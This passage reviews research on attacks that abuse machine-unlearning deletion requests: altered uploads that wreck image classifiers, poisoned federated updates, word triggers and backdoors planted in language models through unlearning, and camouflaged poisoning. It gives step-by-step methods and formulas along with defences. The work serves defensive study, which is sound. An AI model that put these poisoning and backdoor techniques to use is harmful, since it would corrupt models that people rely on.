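An attacker who gets text into a language model may be unable to get it out again. An operator will struggle to link an anonymous comment on someone else's website to the person asking for its deletion. The large providers have also not promised to retrain released models, and approximate unlearning may not remove the text's effect. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that appeared, in standard tests, to have forgotten certain facts. The researchers recovered such facts by changing the questions and using strategic prompts, in up to 84.3 per cent of tests according to eSecurity Planet's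 *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). If the effect of camouflage text persists in the same way, deleting the text may fail to activate the hidden behaviour.

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train copies of a model on their own data. They send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The server never sees the examples, so it cannot filter them or check exactly what a participant wants removed. Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026), in *Does 'federated unlearning' in AI improve data privacy*, warn that there are few safeguards to verify that an unlearning request is legitimate. They describe hypothetical attacks in which repeated requests slowly degrade a model, or well-timed requests shift a financial risk model.

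If a closed group of hospitals trains the model, an outsider would first have to join the group or compromise a member, and the attack is most likely to fail at that step. If anyone can join with a phone, it is more likely to fail at the deletion step. Full retraining would require the remaining devices to take part again, and many federated methods only approximate it, so an attacker has more trouble predicting the result. But an imperfect update can also help the attacker. Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald point out that it may remove the visible traces of a poisoning attack and leave its effects in the model.

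### Fake accounts and bulk requests

Fake accounts let one person plant more data and split a large deletion into many ordinary requests. Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to the controller of a social botnet, who runs many automated accounts through a site's public interface. An operator that traces every planted picture to an account may still not know that one person controls all the accounts.

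When a service files deletion requests for many customers, a burst of nearly identical requests may be innocent. An attacker could also use such a service to hide, since fake customers would be hard to tell from real ones. Organised groups raise the same difficulty. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical guild of romance novelists whose members vote to have all their books removed from a language model. Their requests would be genuine, but could still damage the model's knowledge of the genre. Estimating the whole batch's effect on the model is more useful than counting requests, which won't distinguish the guild from an attacker. The batch needs to be assessed as a whole because examples that are harmless to delete one at a time may cause damage when deleted together.

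### Who asks for deletion, and in what order

Researchers often test unlearning by deleting a random sample of the training data, but real requests are unlikely to be random. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025), for example, predicts that more requests will concern highly engaged users whose interests change quickly. Cianfarani and Cohen's October 2026 study examines how much this matters. It distinguishes adaptive requesters, who see how earlier deletions changed the model before choosing the next one, from those who fix the order in advance. It also distinguishes collective requesters, who know the whole training set, from individuals, who don't know what other people contributed.

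A simple example shows the value of that knowledge. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common kinds of example. The model memorises the label of each kind it has seen and guesses between two labels for any other kind. Deleting every example of one kind raises the error rate by 1/4, because the model then guesses on half of its inputs and gets half of those wrong. Deleting only some of them has no effect. The requester can delete only as many examples as one kind contains on average. Because the number of examples of each kind varies by chance, each kind is small enough to delete completely about half the time.

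A collective requester knows the counts and succeeds if either kind is small enough, which happens with probability 3/4. An individual has to pick one and hope, and succeeds with probability 1/2. The expected increases in error are:

- collective: 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16
- individual: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

In one example, a requester who knows the dataset can do 1.5 times as much harm as one who does not. In another, an individual who adapted each request to the results of earlier ones gained an advantage of only about 6 per cent. Adapting gives a collective requester no advantage against full retraining, because the best set of deletions does not depend on the results of earlier requests.

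Cianfarani and Cohen then trained image classifiers on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch after each batch, and compared four orders of deletion:

- random;
- the pictures that the model classified most confidently first, to represent people who don't want a model to give correct information about them;
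- the pictures whose presence in the training set was easiest to detect first, to represent people worried about privacy; and
- the pictures that contributed most to the model's accuracy first, by an estimate called the Shapley value, which averages how much an example adds to different subsets of the data.

Accuracy fell from about 88 per cent to 83.2 per cent with random deletions and 81.6 per cent with the Shapley order. The other two orders also left it below 84 per cent. When the Shapley requester recalculated its estimates as the dataset shrank, accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent. Recalculating made almost no difference for the orders based on confidence and privacy. Accuracy fell only slightly or not at all when the deletions were made with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the new model to imitate the old one except on the forget set.

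These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary requests. Even after losing 36 per cent of their training data, the models did about as well when people left for plausible personal reasons as when they left at random. The large drop required a requester who knew the entire training set and could direct thousands of deletions. But the study used one dataset and one type of network, and it assumed people's motives without data on real requests. An operator could still use a random deletion of the same size as a baseline and look more closely at any batch that does much more damage.

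### The record of real attacks

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using deletion requests to attack a deployed model, but there are real cases of ordinary poisoning, which involves no deletion. A textbook published by eCampusOntario describes how Twitter users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing racist statements within 24 hours of its release. It also describes extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens with wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers. How often poisoning of any kind happens is also unknown. The security company Vectra AI, in *Data poisoning*, found no figure for it in the analyst and survey sources it checked.

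The cases may be missing because few operators change a model in response to a deletion request. Cianfarani and Cohen say current unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment, and most organisations that answered the European authorities' survey had received no erasure requests in two years.

The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody recognises them. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that many poisoning attacks do not change a model's performance in validation tests. Hu and colleagues' backdoored models, for instance, scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. An operator that noticed a strange error after an update would still have to connect it to a deletion that looked routine, and might not publish what it found.

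For large language models, the first explanation is the more convincing one, because an attack can't work if the deletion never reaches the model. It is weaker for recommenders and moderation classifiers that operators regularly retrain from scratch, because a deletion changes the next version even if the operator uses no unlearning method. The lack of reported attacks on these systems is therefore poor evidence that they are safe, and may also mean that attackers find ordinary poisoning simpler.

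## Checking the data named in a request

An operator has to answer deletion requests even when it knows they can be used to attack its model. Many unlearning methods compute the update from the deleted examples, so a file attached to a request can directly affect the model's new weights. If the requester altered the file or never contributed it, the update removes something the model did not learn from that file. Comparing uploads with the training set can prevent this, but it cannot stop someone who contributed real training data from requesting the deletions that would do the most damage.

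### Over-unlearning

In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered a company that hosts other firms' models and handles deletion requests for them. The host has some test images but not the training data, so it relies on requesters to upload the images they want deleted. The attacker is a user who contributed some of the training images and can alter them before uploading them with a deletion request. The attacker can query the model and see the probability it gives each class, but does not know its weights or architecture.

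The researchers use the term over-unlearning when the model does worse on the requester's class of images than it would have after an honest request. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of dogs, and an honest request to delete some dog pictures would reduce this to 88 per cent. If a request to delete altered versions of the same pictures reduces it to 80 per cent, the model has lost eight percentage points more than it should have.

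The simplest way to make a deletion request reduce a model's accuracy on other classes is to blend each picture in the request with one from another class. When Hu and colleagues deleted 2,000 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, each blended evenly with a picture of a cat, accuracy on cats fell 8.1 points further than it did when the airplane pictures were unaltered. Blending had no measurable effect on two harder datasets.

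A stronger method, called pushing, moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary, where the model gives two classes equal probability. The attacker makes small changes to the picture, checks how the probabilities respond and continues with changes that reduce the model's confidence. The finished pictures look almost the same as the originals. Before any deletion, the classifier recognised 87.8 per cent of airplane test images. Deleting 400 unaltered airplane pictures, a tenth of that class's training images, lowered this to 81.7 per cent. Deleting 400 pushed pictures instead lowered it to about 29.5 per cent, and deleting 2,000 lowered it to around 2 per cent.

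The attacker can also influence which mistakes the model makes. After Hu and colleagues pushed 2,000 airplane pictures towards the "cat" class and deleted them, the model labelled 378 airplane test images as cats, compared with five after an honest deletion.

These are large effects, but few users would have contributed half of a class's training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, pushing lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points more than an honest deletion did. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a request was malicious. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that existing methods often erase too much even without an attacker, especially what the model learned from data similar to the data being removed.

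### Unlearn and Burn

Huang and colleagues designed altered images to do as much damage as possible to the whole model. The designers of unlearning methods normally assume that the forget set is part of the training data, but the methods themselves do not check this. An attacker can therefore submit any set of images X and look for the one that maximises

g(X) = loss on the retain set R of the updated model U(A(D), R, X)

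In the white-box version, the attacker has a full copy of the model and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with real training images.
2. Simulate the operator's unlearning update on the copy and measure the loss on the retained data.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter that loss, by differentiating through the whole update.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

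In the black-box version, the attacker cannot differentiate through the update and estimates the gradient by trial and error. The attacker adds some random noise Δ to the images, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses:

∇g(X) ≈ ½ · [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] · Δ

Since g is the loss after unlearning, each evaluation of g involves a trial deletion. No operator would knowingly carry out thousands of trial deletions for one user, so this attacker has much more access than the term "black-box" suggests. A more realistic attacker could prepare the images on a substitute model. When Huang and colleagues tried this, accuracy on the retained data fell by 48 points on average with ten images, but by less than four with 100.

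The main experiments assume that the attacker holds some of the training images and knows the unlearning method. The researchers used between ten and 100 images, drew five random sets of each size and searched for the most damaging attack settings. In the worst white-box cases, accuracy on test images fell to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where honest deletions left it at around 88 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Requests with ten ImageNet images reduced accuracy on the retained data by 71 points in the worst case and 32 on average, while those with 100 images reduced it by almost 97 points every time. Preparing a CIFAR-10 attack took just over a minute on one data-centre graphics processor.

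Huang and colleagues' black-box results are less clear. Their summary gives a test accuracy of 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 per cent on ImageNet. But their detailed CIFAR-10 results show a loss of at most 38 points on test images, which would leave accuracy at roughly 50 per cent. The summary and detailed results agree for ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions about the attacker. Images prepared for one of the three gradient-ascent methods they tested worked almost as well against either of the others. The attacker didn't need training images either. Ten images that started as random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 67 points, although even a crude comparison with the training set would probably catch them.

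### Why small alterations are enough

Huang and colleagues prove that such attacks exist for a very simple classifier, and the idea takes only a few lines. Each training example is a vector x with a label y of 1 or −1. The model's weights are the sum of the examples multiplied by their labels:

h = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

The model classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with h. To delete an example, the operator subtracts y·x. If the request is honest, this leaves exactly h_R, the weights that full retraining would have produced.

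Suppose an attacker instead submits m examples, each shifted by a small distance ε. The attacker shifts positive examples in the direction of h_R and negative ones in the opposite direction. After multiplication by the labels, all the shifts point the same way and add up. The operator is left with

h_R − mε · h_R/‖h_R‖ = (1 − mε/‖h_R‖) · h_R

Once mε exceeds ‖h_R‖, the factor in brackets is negative and the model reverses every answer. In this simple setting, the vectors have a length of about one and are nearly perpendicular, so ‖h_R‖ is roughly the square root of the number of retained examples. With 400 training examples and ε = 0.5, deleting 40 altered ones would be enough.

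A neural network is far more complicated, but gradient ascent has the same weakness because it also calculates the update from whatever the requester submits. Full retraining and sharded training avoid this weakness by leaving matching records out of the next training run, so if no record matches the upload, the model stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested their altered images only on gradient ascent and two of its variants, and only on image classifiers.

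### Comparing uploads with the training data

An operator could use cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's exact contents, to reject any upload that does not exactly match a training image. This check would catch even the smallest alteration, but it would also reject honest requests. Hu and colleagues point out that an image file changes whenever software compresses it or converts it from PNG to JPEG, and that an operator may be fined under the GDPR for wrongly rejecting a valid request.

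Huang and colleagues therefore tested six more tolerant checks. Four are image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which give similar codes to pictures that look alike. The fifth, LPIPS, compares pictures using the internal features of a neural network. The sixth measures the distance between the pictures' pixel values, so the operator has to keep the images themselves. For each check, the operator has to set a maximum distance from the training images and reject any upload that exceeds it.

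The researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 images and represented honest users with JPEG copies saved at different quality settings. They scored each check by the probability that it would place an attack image further from the original than an honest copy, so a perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker could alter the images without limit, most of the six checks scored above 0.7. Capping the size of the alterations made the attack slightly weaker, but the scores often fell well below 0.5. LPIPS, which had been highly effective against the unlimited attack, became the worst check.

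A score below 0.5 means the attack images tended to be closer to the originals than the honest copies were. JPEG compression changes a picture in ways that have little to do with how the model works, while the attacker makes only the changes that matter to the update. An operator that accepts ordinary JPEG copies will therefore accept many of the attack images too, and a stricter limit would reject honest users' copies first.

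Another option is membership inference, which estimates from a model's answers whether the model was trained on a particular example. The operator would not need to keep any record of the training data. But Hu and colleagues consider the method inaccurate and computationally demanding, and not very effective on models that perform well on new data. They also doubt that general anomaly detection would work, because the host has no collection of typical requests to compare uploads with.

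### Using the operator's own copy

Huang and colleagues propose a better protocol. The operator uses the uploaded image only to search its stored training images, then gives the unlearning method its own copy of the closest match. An altered upload might lead the search to the wrong image, but the attacker's pixels never enter the update. The operator should also take the label from its own records, because the requesters in Hu and colleagues' experiments could supply a false one.

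If the operator searches the entire training set for the closest match to an uploaded picture, a requester could upload one resembling another user's and have that user's data removed. Searching only the requester's own contributions avoids this and is faster.

The main drawback is that the operator has to store the training data for as long as it accepts requests. This also creates a privacy risk, because a thief or a careless employee could expose data that the operator no longer needs for anything else. The host in Hu and colleagues' scenario does without the training data partly for this reason. The operator may also have to keep the examples named in a request a little longer. Full retraining doesn't use them, so the operator can erase them at once, but gradient ascent uses them until the update is complete.

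Keeping only cryptographic hashes takes much less space. If an upload's hash matches a stored one, the file is identical to the training image and the operator can safely use it. This protects the model just as well as a stored copy would, but people who have only a compressed version of their picture would fail the check and need another option, such as picking the upload from their account history. Hashes also carry a privacy risk, as Hu and colleagues note. Anyone who has the list and a particular photograph can check whether it was in the training set, which could be sensitive if the model was trained on patients' scans, for example.

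### Harmful choices of genuine data

The stored copy guarantees that the operator deletes real training data, but some real examples are much more damaging to delete than others. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and used gradient ascent to unlearn each set from the original model. The model's error rate on the retained data was 3.8 per cent after unlearning a typical set and 30.9 per cent after unlearning the worst one.

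To exploit this, an attacker would need to have contributed many images and to work out which ten to delete, perhaps with a substitute model. The danger was greatest for small requests. In these experiments, a request for ten images produced a single update step, and its direction probably depended heavily on which ten they were. Combining several small requests into one update may therefore help. Under full retraining, the gap between the worst and the typical choice instead grew slightly as the forget set got larger. This fits Cianfarani and Cohen's finding that serious damage under full retraining required thousands of carefully chosen deletions.

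Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, showed that an attacker can create images in advance whose deletion is especially damaging to a model. The attacker contributes a few images that help the model to learn, waits until the operator has trained on them, and then asks the operator to delete them. Since the files are unchanged, they pass a hash check, and using the stored copies instead of the uploaded ones is no safer.

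The attacker makes these images by dataset condensation, which packs information from many pictures into a few synthetic ones. If T is the set of real images available to the attacker and M is the small synthetic set, the attacker adjusts M to minimise

‖ average of φ(x) over T − average of φ(m) over M ‖²

Here φ is a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of features. The attacker repeats the calculation with many different random networks, so that the result does not depend on any one of them. The attacker needs some suitable images, but doesn't need to know the operator's model or its unlearning method.

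In the most favourable case for the attacker, a dishonest developer reveals the whole training set. Ma and colleagues made 100 condensed images for CIFAR-10, or 0.2 per cent of the training data. The model's test accuracy was 89.5 per cent before any deletion. The table gives its accuracy after each of four approximate methods removed either ordinary or condensed images.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary images deleted | Condensed images deleted |
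|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| First-order update | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Second-order update | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86.0% | 10.3% |

The first-order method makes the model forget the original images while training it on altered versions, and the second-order method also accounts for how the gradients change. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the weight changes the operator recorded when the model trained on the deleted data. Amnesiac unlearning did by far the worst, leaving the model no better than random guessing among ten classes.

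Ma and colleagues then tested attackers with less information. When a few colluding users shared between 1 and 10 per cent of the training data, deleting the condensed images still reduced accuracy by at least 10 per cent, and an attacker with a tenth of the data did about as much damage as one with all of it. They report that the attack also works for an outsider who has only a similar public dataset, such as plain handwritten digits when the model was trained on digits with coloured backgrounds.

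The results apply to approximate unlearning, and Ma and colleagues don't claim the attack works against exact methods. Full retraining should largely defeat it, because the training set still includes ordinary images that contain the same information. The researchers also chose the strength of each update using ordinary images and then used the same strength for the condensed ones. An operator that watched the model's accuracy during the update could stop sooner, but might then leave the deletion unfinished.

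### Federated models

In federated learning, the server never receives the participants' examples, so it has no stored copy to use when handling a deletion request. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this to change a shared model's answer about one person. In the paper's example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants a rival's customer to get a low rating.

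The attacker controls one or more participants, including their local data and the content of their deletion requests. It does not need the other participants' data, but it does need to know the target customer's record. The attack has two stages. First, the attacker looks through its own data for examples that help the model to rate the target correctly. It estimates the effect of training example z on the loss for target t with an influence function:

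I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and H describes how its gradient changes with the weights. A strongly negative value means the example makes the model more accurate on the target. The attacker selects such examples, all with the same label, alters their features to resemble the target's, and then requests their deletion. The update shifts the model's decision boundary near the target, which changes the rating.

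The attack changed the target's classification in 89 per cent of cases on average across three datasets in which all participants held similar data. These tests used two attackers among ten or 20 participants and a malicious-request ratio of 0.3 per cent. Ordinary deletions changed the classification in only a few per cent of cases. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, so a general accuracy test would not reveal the attack. When participants held different kinds of data, the success rate fell to 84 per cent on CIFAR-10, 70 per cent on customer purchases and 49 per cent on handwritten digits. On real credit records, the closest match to the banking example, the success rate averaged 55 per cent even with similar data.

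The attack also weakens as more honest participants join, because each attacker has less influence on the shared model. A single attacker among 20 participants succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 10 per cent on handwritten digits.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that checks the participants' updates, because the server cannot check their data. They noticed that malicious participants sent unusually large gradients in the early rounds. Their defence finds these outliers with a standard statistical test and multiplies them by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.5 to reduce their effect on the model. The defence is easy to add to an existing system. However, an honest hospital with unusual patients might also send large updates, and an attacker who knows about the test could try to keep each update small.

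### Language and reasoning models

People who ask the operator of a language model to delete data often name a person or a topic instead of a file. The operator may then have no original to compare with the request and may have to collect or write the forget set itself. If it lets the requester supply the text, the requester can use the wording to attack the model.

Unlearning can make a model less reliable even when the deletion request is made in good faith. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that a model can misbehave when a single word from the forget set appears in an unrelated question. The paper compares this to a backdoor, because the model has learned to malfunction when the word appears. The paper proposes adding small random noise to the model's internal representation of ordinary questions during unlearning, which makes the model less sensitive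 to individual words.

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) turns this weakness into an attack. The requester needs to control only the text submitted for deletion, and adds common, harmless words to it. During unlearning, the model comes to associate these words with the material it is supposed to forget. When other users include them in ordinary prompts, the model may invent an answer or wrongly reply that it doesn't know. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 as affected models.

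Ren and colleagues propose a remedy, Scope-aware Unlearning, which adds a term to the training objective that encourages the model to forget only the intended subject. It requires no extra data processing and fits into existing fine-tuning methods. They report that it makes models much more robust to their attack. An operator who still has the original document could also remove the added words by using it instead of the submitted text.

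Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering. They wanted the model to give a wrong answer supported by plausible reasoning, since a reader would easily notice reasoning that didn't support the answer. In one example, a model that judges whether statements are positive or negative calls a negative statement positive after the attack, and justifies this by picking out favourable words such as "superior".

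The first version of this attack uses only genuine training examples. The attacker gives each one a score:

score of example i = ∇(attack objective) · ∇(loss on example i)

A high score means that unlearning the example with gradient ascent would move the weights in the direction the attacker wants, so the attacker requests deletion of the examples with the highest scores. The second version adds the same sequence of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to every example in the request. It was consistently more effective, and when the request covered 5 per cent of the training data, it succeeded three times as often as random additions of the same length.

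In the white-box experiments, the attacker knows the model and all its training data, and can request the deletion of any training example. Few real users could do this, and checking that the examples belong to the requester would stop most of them. In the black-box experiments, the attacker prepares the request with a substitute model and a different dataset. The operator then unlearns examples that the model was never trained on, so checking that the examples are in the training data should defeat this version. The researchers tested models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on narrow tasks, and did not test any defence.

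Li and colleagues devised an attack that damages one subject by having others that overlap with it removed. This attack is harder to stop because the attacker submits only names, not data. They count two subjects as overlapping if the cosine similarity between their representations, after correcting for what all the representations have in common, is at least 0.9 in at least one layer. An attacker without access to the model can make the comparison on another model from the same family.

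The provider's usual check reports success because the named subjects are gone. Li and colleagues suggest a defence that still carries out such requests. Before unlearning, the provider estimates which subjects on a protected list overlap with those in the request. Afterwards, it restores any of these that were damaged, while trying to keep the requested subjects suppressed. They report that this recovers most of the lost knowledge in tests on two model families. But someone has to decide what goes on the protected list, and damage to subjects left off it may go unnoticed.

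Checking requests does not help if the organisation performing the deletion is the attacker. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a company that secretly poisons part of the forget set, so that unlearning it from an openly available language model plants a backdoor. The company then publishes the result as a compliant model. Users would have to test the model themselves.

### An order of checks

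The published attacks suggest four checks, which work best in this order:

1. **Identity.** The operator establishes who is making the request, asking for proof only where the law permits. This comes first because telling a stranger that a picture was in the training set could itself reveal private information. It won't expose one person behind many accounts.
2. **Ownership.** The operator confirms that the requester contributed the data or that the data are about them. This prevents people from deleting other users' examples and limits an attacker's choice to data they supplied or that concern them.
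3. **Presence in the training set.** The operator finds the exact records that the current model trained on. If it stored an upload but never used it for training, it can erase the file and leave the model alone. A failed match is not evidence of bad faith, because the requester may have only a compressed copy, so the operator should offer another way to identify the record.
4. **Substitution of the stored copy.** The operator runs the update with its own version of the data and label, or with an upload whose cryptographic hash matches exactly. If it has neither, it should not feed the upload into an approximate method. It can remove any matching records from the dataset and wait for the next full retraining, filtering the model's outputs in the meantime if the law requires it.

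For a federated model, the server can run only the identity check and has to rely on limiting the updates. For a request that names a topic, the operator can run the third and fourth checks only if it can find the underlying documents. Genuine data that an attacker chose or designed for its effect will pass all four checks, so the operator still has to test the updated model before releasing it.

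## Poisoned training data that takes effect after a deletion

Camouflage points pass every check on a deletion request because they are genuine training examples that the attacker contributed. Full retraining blocks or weakens many attacks on approximate methods, but it does not stop the camouflaged poisoning attack that Di and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. In that attack, the poison takes effect when the model is retrained without the camouflage points.

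### The three datasets

The attacker picks one image, the target, and a wrong label that the model should give it. The target never appears in the training data. The attack works if the model's answer depends on its training data as follows:

- trained on the clean data, the model labels the target correctly;
- trained on the clean data and the poison, it gives the attacker's label;
- trained on the clean data, the poison and the camouflage, it labels the target correctly again.

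The operator first trains a model on the clean data, the poison and the camouflage. The attacker then has the camouflage deleted, the operator retrains on the remaining data, and the new model mislabels the target.

### Cancelling an example by hand

The simplest camouflage is a second copy of each poisoned example with the opposite label. Suppose there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the model gives an example x the score f(x). With a linear loss, −y·f(x), a poisoned example (x, y) and its camouflage (x, −y) contribute

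−y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0

This holds for any weights, so the two gradients also cancel at every training step. Training on all the data therefore gives the same model as training on the clean data alone. Once the operator deletes the camouflage, the term −y·f(x) remains and the poison has its full effect.

A small example shows the reversal. The model's score is the dot product of its weights with the input, and a positive score means class 1. The weights start at zero, and a single training step adds y·x for each training example, where x is the input and y is its label. The target is (1, 1), which belongs to class 1.

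| Training data | Weights | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example (2, 0), label 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| The same, plus poison (0, 3), label −1 | (2, −3) | −1 |
| The same, plus poison and camouflage (0, 3), label 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |

Di and colleagues used this trick against support vector machines, whose hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), isn't linear everywhere. But while the score f(x) stays between −1 and 1, the losses of the two copies add up to 2, so their gradients still cancel.

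Opposite labels are easy to catch. One of the two copies must be mislabelled, which an inspector may notice, and the operator can discard any picture that appears under both labels. The exact cancellation also works only for problems with two classes.

### Gradient matching

To get past an inspector, the attacker needs correctly labelled pictures that have the same effect on the weights as training on the mislabelled target. Calculating the best alterations to the pictures directly would require differentiating through the operator's entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep neural network. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a shortcut called gradient matching, which Di and colleagues use for both the poison and the camouflage.

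If the operator trained on the target with the wrong label, each step would move the weights along a particular gradient. The attacker alters other pictures until their combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

φ = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ · ‖g_poison‖)

Here g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so φ is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

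In one of Di and colleagues' trials, the target was a photograph of a deer that the attacker wanted the model to call a bird. The attacker prepares such a trial as follows:

1. Train a model on the clean data and fix its weights.
2. Choose some ordinary pictures of birds and add small random alterations.
3. Adjust the pixels over 250 steps to reduce φ, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit of 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.
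4. Train a second model on the clean data and the altered birds.
5. Choose some ordinary pictures of deer and repeat the adjustment on the second model, this time matching the gradient of the target with its correct label, "deer".

The birds are the poison and the deer are the camouflage. All of them have correct labels.

The operator's model starts from different random weights and passes through many others during training, so matching gradients at one set of weights doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, every step that lowers the ordinary training loss also pushes the model towards the attacker's label. They found that the alignment stayed positive when a model trained on poisoned data and was negative when it trained on clean data. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned,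 the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of newly initialised models of one common type, ResNet-18.

### How often the attack worked

Di and colleagues report two success rates. The poisoning rate is the share of trials in which a model trained on the clean data and the poison gives the target the attacker's label. The camouflaging rate is the share of those successful trials in which adding the camouflage restores the correct label. The whole attack needs both steps to succeed, so its success rate is the product of the two.

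The support vector machines were trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or machines. The gradient-matching attack used 0.2 per cent poison and 0.4 per cent camouflage. When pixels could change by up to 8, poisoning worked in 70 per cent of trials, and camouflaging worked in all of those. When they could change by up to 16, poisoning always worked, but camouflaging worked in only 70 per cent of trials. Larger changes therefore made the poison stronger but harder to hide, and the whole attack succeeded in 70 per cent of trials at both limits. Attacks using opposite labels did worse, succeeding in 50 per cent of trials at the lower limit and 40 per cent at the higher one.

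They then attacked six types of neural network on the full ten-class problem. The poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6 per cent of the data, or about 300 pictures.

| Network | Poisoning | Camouflaging, where poisoning worked | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
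| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% |

Hiding the poison was harder than making it work, especially on the last three networks. But each row is based on only five trials, so a different outcome in one trial would change that row's figure in the last column by 20 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about ResNet-34, since its main text says camouflaging succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time.

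Deleting the camouflage and retraining changed overall accuracy by about half a percentage point or less on four of the six networks. Accuracy fell by two to three points on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which an operator might notice, but the fall would not show which image was the target. The operator could compare the old and new models' answers, but to reveal the attack, the comparison would have to include the target or a very similar image.

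How well camouflage hides poison depends on the relative amounts of each. In a further set of six trials on ResNet-18, 1 per cent of camouflage hid 1 per cent of poison 80 per cent of the time, but hid 1.5 per cent of poison only 20 per cent of the time. The attacker seems to lose little poisoning power by using camouflage, because 1 per cent of poison worked as often as 2 per cent.

Operators often flip and rotate training pictures at random to improve accuracy. Di and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of poisoning from 100 to 60 per cent but raised that of camouflaging from 20 to 100 per cent, so the whole attack worked more often.

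The results on larger photographs are weaker. Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 900 training pictures per class. The whole attack succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of trials on Imagenette and about 38 per cent on Imagewoof, and for this the researchers had to alter about 13 per cent of the training pictures. Accuracy shifted by up to seven points. An attacker may not need to alter such a large share, since Geiping and colleagues had poisoned the full ImageNet dataset by altering only 0.1 per cent of it. Di and colleagues did not test camouflage at that scale.

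Targeting several images at once was also difficult. With ten target images on CIFAR-10, poisoning succeeded 21 per cent of the time and camouflaging 15 per cent.

### Testing in private

Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a credible threat, because the attacker can prepare many versions, test each on their own computer and upload only one that works. If each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is

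1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The attack takes a modest amount of computing time. With the researchers' unoptimised code, preparing a set of poison or camouflage pictures took about 1.5 hours, and each training run took about 45 minutes. One full attempt needs two sets of pictures and two training runs, so ten attempts would take about 45 hours.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for a fixed target. In the experiments, each new random seed changed the target image and the classes as well as the planted pictures. A 20 per cent rate could therefore mean that every target is vulnerable one time in five, or that one target in five is easy and the rest are nearly impossible. An attacker who will accept any of ten targets gains a lot from repeated attempts in both cases, but one who needs a particular picture of a particular politician gains much less if most targets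 are nearly impossible.

A version that works in the attacker's private tests can also fail on the operator's model, which starts from different random weights and may have trained on different data. The attacker can account for the random weights by testing each version on several newly trained models, which takes 45 minutes per model.

### Why better unlearning does not help

In the notation used for unlearning, the camouflage is the forget set F, and the clean data and the poison together are the retain set R. Let T be the set of models that give the target the attacker's label. Exact unlearning must produce models with the same probabilities as full retraining, A(R). If full retraining produces a model in T 80 per cent of the time, exact unlearning must do the same. The operator cannot solve the problem by deleting F more thoroughly, because a compromised model is a correct result of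 the deletion.

Approximate unlearning with a formal guarantee inherits much of the problem. Rearranging its inequality gives

P(unlearned model ∈ T) ≥ e^(−ε) · (P(A(R) ∈ T) − δ)

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the chance of a compromised model is still at least 72 per cent. With ε = 2, the minimum drops to about 11 per cent, but the actual chance could be higher. To protect the target, the method would have to differ noticeably from full retraining, for instance by leaving in the model some of the influence of the camouflage, which the operator was supposed to remove.

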